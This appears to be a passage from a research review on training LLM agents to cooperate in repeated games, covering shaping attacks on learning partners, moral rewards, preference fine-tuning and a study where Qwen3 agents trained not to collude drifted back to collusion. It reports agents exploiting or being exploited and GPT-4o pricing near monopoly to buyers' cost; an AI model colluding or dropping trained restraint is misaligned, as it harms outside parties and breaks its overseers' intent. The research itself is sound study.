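The same method led to cooperation when the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 points to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. The learner then averaged 2.86 points, close to the 3 it would get from constant mutual cooperation. In a stag hunt, both players get 4 points if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points each in this game. When a shaper played a learner, both averaged 3.96.

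These results come from one very small model that answered with a single letter. Garcia Segura and colleagues also adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, which attackers could do only if they could practise first. This type of attack requires a partner that keeps learning from its games, so a company can prevent it by fixing its agent's parameters. However, a fixed agent can still be exploited in the way GPT-OSS was.

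### Rewarding moral conduct

Developers can also reward an agent for something other than its own payoff, rather than change how it learns from that payoff. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024) describes training agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two ethical theories. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward penalises an agent for breaking a rule, here by defecting on a partner who has just cooperated.

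With payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the players' combined payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent that maximises this sum should always cooperate, since that raises the total from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector. The model trained with this sum as its reward always cooperated, whatever its opponent did, which makes it easy to exploit.

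Similar rewards have left other agents open to exploitation. The cooperators that lost heavily to greedy agents in Trust-and-Split had also been rewarded for the sum of both payoffs. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded a shaper for both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, it ended up cooperating while its partner defected. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes earlier research in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could make models more vulnerable to selfish agents.

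The deontological reward penalises only betrayal of a cooperator, so it allows an agent to retaliate. But it doesn't reward retaliation, so an agent trained on this reward alone has no incentive to protect itself. The reward would also need to give some weight to the agent's own payoff.

In the same study, a model that had learned a selfish strategy unlearned it after further training with moral rewards, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that these games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned anything general.

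*Pedagogical Games* reports that a model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings after training with moral rewards on numerical games that contained no moral language. The reduction occurred only when the training used repeated public goods games, rather than two-player reciprocity games, and when the difficulty suited the model. A company therefore can't assume that training an agent to reciprocate with one partner will improve its conduct elsewhere.

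The choice of objective can matter for groups too. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), teams running on a Qwen model never succeeded in a common-pool game or a public goods game with a minimum target. After the researchers optimised for group welfare, success rates were high. Some successes were inefficient, because players could contribute more than the target required.

Getting agents to cooperate may not require training every one of them. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues trained a single "seed" agent to cooperate, and its behaviour spread to untrained agents as they interacted. They tested this in a social dilemma with group discussion and in a simulated world where agents compete for resources and negotiate in pairs. The spread of cooperation doesn't by itself show that the seed can protect itself, since cooperation can also look successful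 when an agent accepts bad terms.

### Training on stated preferences

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked examples rather than rewarding its own attempts. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used it to give GPT-4o preferences defined by a formula. Before this training, in a prisoner's dilemma where players move in turn, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, compared with 30% for people. Its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did.

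Lu and colleagues summarised these choices with a formula that also covers concerns about fairness:

utility = (1 − k) × expected own payoff + k × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − e × expected shortfall − g × expected lead

The shortfall is how far a player finishes behind the other player, and the lead is how far it finishes ahead. The weight k measures Kantian moral concern, which is how much the player considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The weight e measures envy, and g measures guilt.

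The estimated guilt weight was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. When a player who is ahead gives away one point, the gap narrows by two, which reduces guilt by twice the guilt weight. That reduction is worth 1.22 points to GPT-4o, more than the point it gives up, but only 0.48 to the average person. The estimate fits GPT-4o's equal splits as a dictator, but Lu and colleagues caution that the weights only summarise its behaviour and do not reveal its true preferences.

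They then trained two versions of GPT-4o. One maximised its own payoff, while the other also gave weight to what would happen if both players followed the same strategy. They calculated the best choices under each set of preferences and used these, with the reasoning behind them, as training examples.

The two versions also behaved differently in a market where two firms repeatedly set prices. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, all the models charged more than the competitive price. The original GPT-4o charged the most, close to the monopoly price, and the moral version charged the least. When the prompt emphasised competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price, the original slightly more and the moral version significantly less.

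Cooperation between sellers harms buyers, who are not players in the game. GPT-4o, whose willingness to cooperate looks generous in a prisoner's dilemma, set the worst prices for buyers in this market. The moral version was better for buyers but may have hurt its own firm by pricing below the competitive level.

Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuning can instil specific preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, when trained on either of two attitudes to risk, applied that attitude precisely to new choices. The new choices concerned only risk, so the result does not show that a preference for treating others fairly would be equally stable.

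### Trained restraint when collusion pays

An agent may abandon its restraint if experience shows that this brings higher rewards. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B not to collude and then had eight copies play together for three rounds. The model's parameters stayed fixed during these games, but each agent's prompt included everyone's earlier choices and results.

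Each agent started with one unit of capital. If enough agents colluded to reach a threshold, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise, it shrank by 20%. Agents that did not collude kept their capital unchanged.

With a threshold of four, the untrained model colluded in 76.8% of first-round choices. Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced this to 57.1%, and reinforcement learning to 35.7%. Collusion increased again over the following rounds.

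The payoffs help explain why, since an agent gains on average from colluding in a single round if the chance of success is above 50%. If the other seven agents collude independently, at least three of them do so in 87% of cases when each colludes 57.1% of the time, and in 48% of cases when each colludes 35.7% of the time. Even the more effective training therefore left collusion close to breaking even, and a few early successes could make it look profitable.

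Collusion also rose when the threshold was two. When it was six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The restraint therefore lasted mainly where collusion brought no benefit.

One published example follows eight agents trained with reinforcement learning. Five chose to share information in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The agents' reasoning shows that some held back at first because it seemed safest, then started sharing after seeing the others succeed.

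This is limited evidence that the agents became willing to exploit others. Collusion in this game leaves the non-colluders no worse off, and the example suggests that the agents gave up caution rather than a moral rule. The percentages are also consistent with samples of only 56 choices each, from eight agents in seven settings. However, the researchers drew the training examples from the same seven settings, so unfamiliar situations do not explain why the agents' restraint faded.

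Training held up better in a bargaining experiment. Han, Xiong and colleagues split eight agents into two sides, one assigned to raise a number and the other to lower it. Over six rounds, the agents made proposals, scored one another's and exchanged comments. The untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 mini increasingly failed to push in their own side's direction, while a version of Qwen3-4B trained to keep to its role rarely failed to. That training would help a client whose agent faces pressure to concede, but it could also make the agent hold out when a concession would be fairer.
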